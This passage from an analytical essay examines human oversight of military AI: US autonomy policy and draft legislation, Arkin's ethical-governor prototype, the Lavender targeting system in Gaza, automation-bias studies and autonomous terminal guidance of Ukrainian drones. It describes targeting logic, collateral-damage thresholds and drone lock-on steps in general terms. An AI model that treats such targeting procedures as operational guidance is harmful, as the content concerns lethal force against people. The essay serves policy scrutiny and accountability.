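In response to the report on the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing a practice that the directive does not require. The statement is also hard to reconcile with automatic weapons already in service, such as Patriot and Phalanx. It is true only if the official did not count them as AI or did not consider their shots critical decisions.

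Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that the approval process is dangerous. When he announced the new headquarters on 30 September, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Delay does carry a risk, since a defensive gun that hasn't been approved can't stop a drone like the one that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

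Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials are to grant interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The department said the memo did not change the rules on operational use.

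The memo would get weapons like the hypothetical depot gun into use faster. Because the gun is exempt from the senior reviews, it relies on the ordinary safety and legal checks, which Hegseth wants to shorten. Shorter checks may be reasonable for a gun that fires only at small drones over a remote depot, but the same gun would deserve more caution near an airport. Officials under pressure can see the effects of delay at once, but may not notice a missed fault until the gun hits the wrong aircraft.

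Critics think the government is loosening the rules. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that an update that significantly weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed people in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy would then have a reason, he wrote, to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

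Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Among other things, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support software recommends the targets, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

Others object that the policy is vague. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that Trump's memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who would carry it out. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted there, said that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The same objection applies to the 2023 directive, since a Pentagon that wants more autonomy can reinterpret "appropriate" without changing the text.

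The 2023 directive still requires human judgment, contrary to Human Rights Watch's claim that Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026 dropped the requirement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described it as established policy six months after the memo. At most, Hegseth left the requirement out of the memo, which would signal different priorities but not repeal the rule. According to Liang, the memo did require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

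### Congress tries to write the rules into law

A law would be harder to loosen than a directive. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence act for 2027 that would turn the existing review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require autonomous weapons to:

- allow supervision by human operators and a way to intervene or end an engagement;
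- include a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record would help to establish how often these weapons nearly hit the wrong target, which is unclear from Patriot's history. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

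The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and did not set out to stop it. It also kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans lethal force by autonomous systems without such judgment. The draft's effect therefore still depends a good deal on what "appropriate" means.

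The committee took most of this language from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill text (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) offers a partial definition, sorting weapons into two levels of human judgment by the risk to human life or safety if they failed. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate to high risk. The depot gun could fall under Level 2, even though it is exempt from senior review, because a misdirected shot could kill a helicopter crew.

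The House of Representatives passed a less specific version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to it. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to it by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise. Unless Congress enacts one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts over in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

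## Arkin's ethical governor: rules of war written into the machine

Directive 3000.09 gives duties to the people who design, approve and command autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require engineers to write the law of war into the software. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write it in, with money from the US Army Research Office. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a robot's decision to fire and can block it. He described it in a technical report in 2007 and a book in 2009.

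The governor would partly restore a military robot's ability to refuse, which civilian systems have. The robot would still attack, but only when its orders required it and no rule forbade it. The 2007 report's conclusion, reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), describes these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

### The case for a robot soldier

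Arkin hypothesizes, for several reasons, that robots could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so if it can't tell whether a man is a fighter, it can hold fire where a soldier might shoot first to be safe. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It may come to have better sensors than a person, and it can combine more information before it fires. People under stress also tend to fit what they see to what they expect, which Arkin thinks partly explains the Vincennes disaster.

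The Vincennes case supports Arkin up to a point, since the crew made the mistake rather than the computer. But in the British Tornado case, the computer made the first mistake and fear didn't cause it, so leaving emotion out of the decision removes only one cause of wrongful killing.

The same project included an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56% of respondents rejected the killing of people by autonomous robots, 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so these figures don't represent public opinion. They do suggest that many people would not be satisfied with a robot that was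 only as lawful as a soldier.

### From the decision to the weapon

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) built a prototype of the governor for a simulated drone. An engagement runs as follows:

1. Before the mission, a "responsibility advisor" tells the operator who will be responsible for the robot's use of force, and somebody has to accept that responsibility. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype of this component.
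2. Recognition software labels each possible target, for example as a fighter or a civilian, and attaches a certainty, *λ*. The robot may attack only if *λ* reaches a threshold, *τ*, which people set before the mission.
3. The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a hospital".
4. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the shot.
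5. It checks a list of obligations, meaning orders that require an attack. If none applies, it also blocks the shot.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would stop the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians and buildings. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.

Let *ρ* be the lethal action that the robot's controller proposes, *F* the set of prohibitions and *O* the set of obligations. Let *A* mean that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility. The first five steps then amount to this rule:

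*ρ* may go ahead ⇔ *A* ∧ (*λ* ≥ *τ*) ∧ (∀*c* ∈ *F*: *c* is false) ∧ (∃*c* ∈ *O*: *c* is true)

In words, the robot may fire only if it has authority and a reason, it is certain enough of the target, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies. Otherwise the governor replaces *ρ* with a "null response", so the robot holds fire and continues its mission. The governor also reports which rule prevented firing, so that the robot's planning software or a commander can try something else. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner.

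Soldiers' orders often permit them to fire, but Arkin's robot fires only when an order requires it to. This makes the robot more restrained than a soldier where its orders have a gap, because it then holds fire. It is less restrained in another way, because a soldier who may fire can decide that a particular truck isn't worth attacking, while the robot must fire once an obligation applies and the other checks are satisfied.

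The governor keeps the law of war in a long-term memory, which people can change only with permission from two authorised key-holders. It keeps the rules of engagement for each mission in a separate short-term memory. The operator can override the governor by stopping a shot it allows or ordering one it has blocked. If the operator orders a blocked shot, the system would send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards, which Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks.

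Arkin argues in a paper for the United Nations that a human remains in the loop "at the highest level" because a person gives the robot its mission, though this is not what "in the loop" usually means.

### Fighters at a funeral

In the first of two simulated missions, the drone is allowed to attack inside two designated zones. In one zone, it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. To demonstrate the governor, the researchers had programmed the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the controller proposes a strike.

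The drone has authority to strike and has identified the soldiers with enough certainty, so *A* is true and *λ* is above *τ*. The researchers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor records that the target is near one, as well as inside the zone. One of the prohibitions applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the strike without evaluating the obligations or choosing a weapon.

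The coded rule is broader than the law it is based on. Its written description prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocks an attack on any target near such property, including a tank parked down the road. This protects the cemetery better but also gives fighters a reason to stay near cemeteries. Because the rule protects the place and not the people in it, if the mourners were villagers whom the software had mistaken for soldiers, they would lose its protection once they went home.

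### A convoy beside a hospital

In the second mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor finds no violated prohibition, and an obligation requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore turns to the weapons, for which the researchers used hypothetical figures:

| Weapon | Chance of stopping the convoy | Radius of harm to fighters | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
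|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for civilians is always twice the radius for fighters, as a safety margin. The amount of collateral damage the governor allows depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The convoy is at level 2.

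The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries different release positions. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for level 2. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

This isn't necessarily the least harmful attack. According to the published algorithm, the governor tries a weaker weapon only if the stronger one fails its checks, so it would not have considered the drone's four Hellfire missiles once the bomb had passed. Their assumed radius of harm to civilians is a hundredth of the bomb's. On the researchers' figures, four missiles would have a 59% chance of stopping the convoy if their chances of success are independent. The governor also doesn't consider different attack times, so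 it can't compare attacking now with waiting until the convoy has driven past the taxi. Commanders who must choose methods that limit civilian harm would have to consider both the weaker weapon and the later attack.

### What the simulations took as given

The simulations show that the governor's logic works if its inputs are right. Arkin and colleagues call it "a major assumption" that a robot can identify targets accurately despite the fog of war. The researchers simulated the drone, its sensors and its weapons, and had not yet settled how the governor should use outside intelligence to check a target's identity. They give no error rate. They also did not compare the robot with soldiers in the same situations, which a test of Arkin's hypothesis would require.

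In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to find ways to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. Its contractors develop benchmarks rather than the systems themselves. A good benchmark could test a governor on hundreds of varied missions instead of two. But people would first have to agree on the right answers, which is harder for the taxi case than for the hospital case.

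### Whether the machine can tell who is who

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replied to Arkin in 2010 with *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (cited in Lucas 2021). His main objection is that rules are of little use to a machine that can't tell whom they apply to. Robots lack the sensors and software to distinguish civilians from fighters reliably. Better cameras alone wouldn't be enough, because the difference often depends on what people intend and what is happening around them.

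In the hypothetical district of 100,000 people, most of the 980 civilians whom the software wrongly flagged would not be in hospitals or cemeteries, so the governor's prohibitions wouldn't cover them. The governor would treat those with certainty scores above *τ* as fighters at every later step. Raising *τ* would take some civilians off the list, along with some real fighters, but it would reduce the civilians' share of the list only if the software generally gave them lower scores than real fighters.

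Arkin replies that soldiers find the same task hard, and that robots may do it better in future even though they can't yet. His design also allows a robot to gather more evidence before it attacks when a target is uncertain. His forecast is plausible, but it means the governor's value depends on recognition software that his team assumed rather than built.

Others think critics like Sharkey set too high a standard for autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics define these weapons too broadly and hold them to a standard that isn't part of the principle of distinction. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. These are good points about a weapon that a commander sends into empty desert, where it may not need to recognise civilians at all. They are a weaker defence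 of Arkin's robot, which has to pick out enemies near hospitals and apartment buildings.

### Proportionality without a unit

The law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The prototype uses five levels of military necessity instead, but somebody has to assign the levels and decide what counts as "low" or "high" damage. The researchers describe the necessity of the targets in the mission area as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another. At level 5, their table rules out no category of damage, although the law forbids excessive harm however valuable the target is. The researchers stress that the values are purely hypothetical.

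Arkin told Weng in an interview that the logic doesn't have to be deep, because so much is explicit in the rules of war. That is true of the ban on attacking hospitals. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the governor isn't designed to work out the right balance. People would decide how important a target is, and the software would then be used to limit the damage. This leaves the hardest judgment to people, but they would have to make it before the mission, when they don't yet know about the taxi.

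### Weapons that only hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of its kind, but consider reasoning about everything that is ethically permissible too prone to error. Their Australian proposal for "minimally-just autonomy" leaves out both the obligations and the calculation of proportionality. People choose the target. The weapon looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, signals of surrender and people who are out of the fight, and aborts the attack if it unexpectedly finds any of them. Engineers could also program in the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.

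Mistakes have different consequences in the two designs. If Arkin's robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it may attack him without human approval. If the Australian weapon misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, a lawful attack fails, which may endanger the soldiers relying on it. The software could still increase civilian harm if planners checked targets less carefully because they expected the weapon to catch their errors.

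An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime, that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon should respond only to protected objects that planners didn't expect. The last condition makes cheating harder, but it also means the weapon won't stop planners who know that a building carries a red cross and wrongly decide to attack it.

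Enemies might also use markings that fool the software but not people. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs to look weathered, and a neural network classified them all as speed-limit signs. A second team's software, which locates a sign in the image before classifying it, recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz infer that such tricks are hard to carry out in the field, though they call for more research. They want governments to share the code and images openly so that outsiders can find weaknesses. They argue for testing such weapons but report no trial of one.

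Better markings would make protected people and places easier for a weapon to recognise. *A next-generation protective emblem* lists several alternatives to a painted flag, including radio signals, radar beacons, emblems visible to infrared devices, and GPS data that protected facilities send to the warring parties. It also proposes an emblem designed for the sensors of autonomous weapons, which hospitals, ambulances and medics could carry. A shepherd has no right to wear the red cross, so a weapon that looks only for protected signs would offer him no protection unless he happened to be near one or made a gesture that it recognised as surrender.

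## Lavender in Gaza: human approval of machine-suggested targets

Arkin assumed in his simulations that software could tell fighters from civilians. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to help identify suspected fighters, and people have decided whether to strike them. If the software marked a civilian as a fighter, his safety depended on the people who reviewed his name.

Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from anonymous officers. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools in the war that began on 7 October 2023. The military disputes much of their account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check such claims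 unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

### Three systems

Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that an interviewee in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary about the bombing, said Lavender looks at how people use their mobile phones.

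Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It couldn't establish exactly what data Lavender uses. But *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) explains that Israeli military publications described linking people to armed groups through social contacts, shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. Families who flee bombing also change addresses and borrow phones.

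The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other facilities to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day during an operation in May 2021. These figures count the targets identified, whether or not Israel struck them.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they enter their family homes. Officers told Abraham that the military usually attacked them there, often at night, because homes were the easiest places to find them.

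In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The need for approval limited the bombing at first. According to an Israeli newspaper account retold by Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the military chief told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the military said it had struck 15,000, or about 430 a day, though it didn't necessarily find all of them with AI.

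### What the officers claimed

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men, according to a Guardian article that Ednews reposted. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers also said that the military knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure from an internal assessment rather than an independent audit. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list shouldn't have been on it. The 10% is a share of the people on the list, so unlike the 1% error rate in the hypothetical district of 100,000 people, it doesn't need adjusting for how rare fighters are.

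Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender marked, Dawn reported. It had previously permitted none in attacks on junior fighters. For some battalion or brigade commanders, it authorised more than 100 deaths.

Three officers said that the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones (TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*). One officer's account suggests that the cost of bombs protected some civilians better than the rules did. The officer said the military would spare a junior fighter in a high-rise, because killing him required an expensive bomb that destroys a single floor, but could kill him and everyone else inside if his building had only a few floors.

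### The military's reply

On the day the investigation appeared, the military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one (The Washington Times, 2024). It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own restrictions. It also told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters eligible for attack (Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024).

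The military published a longer reply on 1 October 2026, after *NAZA* came out. Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, summarises its main points:

- AI has never independently selected targets. Intelligence officers identify them, other specialists plan the strikes, and commanders decide.
- The military's directives have never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.
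- Most of the film's interviewees describe only the early intelligence work, so they don't know how commanders reached their final decisions.
- The military assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

It also blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in homes, schools and hospitals. In The Times of Israel's *The airstrikes we canceled*, a reservist who worked in air force planning defends the civilian estimate as "a brake". He writes that when the estimate is high, planners choose a smaller bomb, change the angle or time, warn residents or cancel the strike.

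Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, so AI hasn't selected the target independently. A rule that analysts must verify each name doesn't show they did so in October 2023. The 2024 statement that no system identifies suspected fighters is harder to reconcile with *NAZA*, because one interviewee appears to have helped develop a machine-learning system for that purpose.

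### One name, from score to strike

Suppose Lavender marks a baker who has changed phones twice and shares a chat group with a Hamas fighter. The table compares the officers' testimony with the military's description of the process. The military's description comes from its statements, the reservist and a military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*.

| Stage | How someone could save the baker | Officers' testimony | Military's account |
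|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | An analyst discovers that he isn't a fighter | Staff could adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence | Analysts investigate, then a separate intelligence officer verifies the information |
| Planning | Planners conclude that too many neighbours would die | Early rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter | Planners estimate the harm and look for ways to reduce it |
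| Legal review | A lawyer finds the evidence too weak or the expected harm excessive | The six officers' main claims don't concern this stage | Lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan |
| Command approval | The commander rejects the strike or sends it back | Officers attacked junior fighters "without a second thought" | The commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage |
| Strike | Someone calls it off because he is out or children have arrived | "Where's Daddy?" signalled his return, but some strikes killed the families of absent men | New information can change the decision, and the aircrew make the final call |

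In theory, the baker has five chances to be spared, but the later ones depend heavily on the first. Once an analyst has accepted him as a fighter, planners and commanders count his death as a military advantage and weigh his neighbours' lives against it. A lawyer might notice the mistake, but only if the file contains evidence against the identification.

The 20-second check that the target is male catches a woman whom Lavender has marked by mistake, but it wouldn't help the baker either, because he is a man.

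### What has come out since

A New York Times investigation in December 2024 gave the strongest support for part of the officers' account. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the newspaper's journalists examined dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes on a much wider range of targets, including junior fighters, even if up to 20 civilians might die. World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet, noted that no other major American news organisation had claimed to have seen the document.

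The military acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds for civilian harm, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The order is consistent with this, since it let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. The order alone doesn't show whether those officers then considered if 20 deaths would be excessive for each target or treated any number up to 20 as acceptable, which is the point in dispute.

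*NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, added testimony from 24 military insiders and built on investigations from 2023 to 2025, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). One interviewee put Lavender's error rate at 15% instead of 10%, and said the system had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because one person can have several phones and the system may have changed. The film-makers say they checked the testimony against classified documents and spoke to more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

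The film's most shocking claim, an interviewee's statement that commanders once approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, is one of its weakest. The military flatly denies it. The Times of Israel found no supporting evidence in the film and noticed that the subtitles had changed the quotation from "There was an approval of, like, 500 for a single person" to "There was approval once to kill 500 for one human target".

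Outsiders still don't know how many strikes began with a name from Lavender, how many marked names reviewers rejected, or how accurate the system was in an independent test.

### Accurate software can still help to kill civilians

Lavender's accuracy affects how likely a listed person is to be a fighter, while the civilian-death limit affects how many other people commanders are willing to kill along with him. Debates about Lavender often confuse these two controls.

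Suppose software marks 100 men as fighters and the military bombs their homes, killing each man and the six civilians who live with him. If 10 of the men are not fighters, the strikes kill 610 civilians. Perfect software would leave out those 10 men, sparing them and the 60 people who live with them, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 540 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes, even with the less accurate software.

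Israeli officials' own estimate also suggests that misidentification was not the main cause of civilian deaths. They believe two to three civilians died for every fighter over the whole war, according to The Times of Israel. A 10% error rate alone would have led to one civilian death for every nine fighters killed. The estimate covers ground fighting and every kind of strike, so it can't measure Lavender's effect, but better identification alone could not have brought the ratio close to zero.

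A strike on a correctly identified fighter can still be disproportionate, and the number of civilians in the house isn't enough to determine whether it is. JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike*, by a former Israeli officer, describes a hypothetical operative at home with his wife and children, directing a suicide bomber towards a crowded shopping mall. Killing him might save dozens of people. If he were instead a junior fighter asleep beside his family, the expected advantage would be much smaller. The commander therefore still has to judge each strike, even if a fixed limit permits 20 civilian deaths in both cases.

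Even an accurate list and a strict limit fail if the target isn't there. One *NAZA* interviewee described a night of strikes on the homes of several Hamas company commanders, whose families died while the commanders were out fighting. The film gives no date for these strikes. An accurate phone location is also useful only if someone checks who has the phone. A soldier recalled that the military bombed an apartment where a man had left his phone, killing his two daughters.

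Ben Daniel argues that approving strikes one by one hides the total number of expected civilian deaths. This is a good point whether or not one accepts his broader claim that Israel used AI to commit genocide. If officers approve 1,000 strikes with 20 expected civilian deaths each, they have accepted 20,000 deaths without anyone having to approve that number. A running total would show commanders how many deaths their limits add up to, though each attack would still have to pass the legal test.

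The analysts Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak raise a more basic legal objection in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about an analysis that concludes Lavender itself violates humanitarian law. That conclusion is much stronger if staff treated a high score as enough to make someone a target than if they used Lavender only to find files that deserved closer investigation.

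### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use advice in a simple military task. The participants were about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

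They did so in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. The suggestion must often have matched their first answer, so they gave way in a larger share of actual disagreements. When the suggestion came from an AI, the results varied with experience and skill:

- People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most.
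- People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, against 18% for those who got all five right.
- Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

People with a little knowledge of AI were therefore the most likely to follow its recommendations. Drzymala and colleagues suspected something similar among Patriot crews, whose technical specialists worried most about automation bias.

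Switching answers on advice can also correct a mistake, and Horowitz and Kahn checked how often it did. Among people who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, switches corrected an error about as often as they introduced one. Among those who had done equally badly but knew a lot about AI, nearly 70% of such switches were corrections.

The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even without a time limit. Trained analysts should have more reason to trust their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that later studies look at people who do this work.

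*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. The study presents these results as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and suggests that training can reduce the risk.

That is encouraging, but we may not be able to infer much about Lavender from it. Participants in an experiment can reject a suggestion without consequences. The officers in Gaza described reviewing dozens of names a day under pressure for more targets. They were doing this soon after an attack in which many of them had lost people they knew. One said that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made the work easier.

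Commanders had also reportedly given staff sweeping permission to adopt the list. If so, the short reviews were a matter of policy, not just individual officers' bias, and training would not give an officer more than 20 seconds per name. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that decisions higher up in a military can cause harm even if operators don't over-trust the machine.

### Making approval a real check

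Reviewers need enough time to change their minds, and allowing that time for identification takes less staff time than it sounds. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly one day's work for 20 people. At ten minutes per name, the same 20 people would need about a month of ten-hour days. Ten minutes may still be too short, but staff can check whether a man is a fighter long before anyone knows when he will be home, whereas a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile can't do its checks that far ahead.

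Extra time helps only if reviewers have other evidence to check. A second officer who reads the same phone data will probably make the same mistake about the baker. A witness, an intercepted conversation or footage of him working at his bakery every day could reveal the mistake. The reservist writes that intelligence targets need corroboration from two independent sources, which would be a strong safeguard if staff applied it to every junior fighter. Two databases that both copied an old phone record would count as one source.

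Reviewers could also write down their own conclusion before seeing the machine's score, so that supervisors can see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing it. This doesn't remove the bias, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants did the same and many still changed their answers.

A record of rejections would show whether the review catches anything. If 10% of the names are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they are missing at least nine errors out of ten. Supervisors could test the reviewers by mixing in the files of people they know to be civilians and counting how many the reviewers approve. The record should include the reason for each rejection, so that nobody can send the same name to a more lenient officer without new evidence.

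Such a record could also support the military's case. If it showed that reviewers in October 2023 regularly rejected names from Lavender for good reasons, it would be strong evidence against the claim that they were a rubber stamp.

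## Drones in Ukraine: limits on target, area and time when the link is lost

The officers in Gaza could reject a name if they had doubts. In Ukraine, a drone pilot may lose contact with the weapon in flight. If software then continues the attack, nobody can call it off, so before launch people have to set any limits that will protect civilians.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Pilots fly most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching live video from the drone's camera and sending commands back, usually by radio. Both armies jam these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammers, and trees or buildings may block the signal. A pilot can fly for several kilometres without trouble and then lose the video just before impact.

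Both sides responded to jamming with drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers can't affect. Engineers are already developing countermeasures to the cables, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, and the next step is software that finishes the attack by itself. Another reason for such software is that pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer (2026) notes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and a drone that needs no pilot exposes fewer of them.

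The simplest such software provides terminal guidance over the last stretch of the flight. Engineers attach a small module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, to an ordinary drone, as a speaker explains in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. An attack then runs like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target by video.
2. The pilot marks an object on the screen, such as a truck, and the software locks on to it.
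3. The software finds the same truck in each new video frame and steers towards it, whether or not the link still works.
4. The drone hits the truck and explodes.

The software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. A press article, *Engines of war*, gives a distance of two kilometres or more in good conditions.

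Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, claims that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, Breaking Defense reported in March 2025. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures count every drone that reaches its target, whether or not the target is lawful. When jamming stopped a drone from reaching a badly chosen target, it also protected civilians nearby, and terminal guidance removes that protection. However, a drone that stays on course is less likely to crash in a residential area.

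### From one truck to any truck

Designers can leave more and more of the choice of target to the software.

| What a person chooses | What the software does | Whether a person can abort |
|---|---|---|
| One object, and steers the drone to it | Little or nothing | Until the link fails, after which the drone usually misses |
| One object, by locking on to it | Follows the object and hits it | Only while the link works |
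| One place, such as a petrol station | Selects an object there | Only if the drone has a working link |
| An area and a class of target, such as tanks | Searches the area, selects a target and attacks it | Only if the drone has a working link |
| An area alone | Attacks whatever it detects | Only if the drone has a working link |

A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Some have an operator who picks each target, while others search for a class of target by themselves. Israel's Harpy, which has been in service for decades, looks for radar signals and attacks their source.

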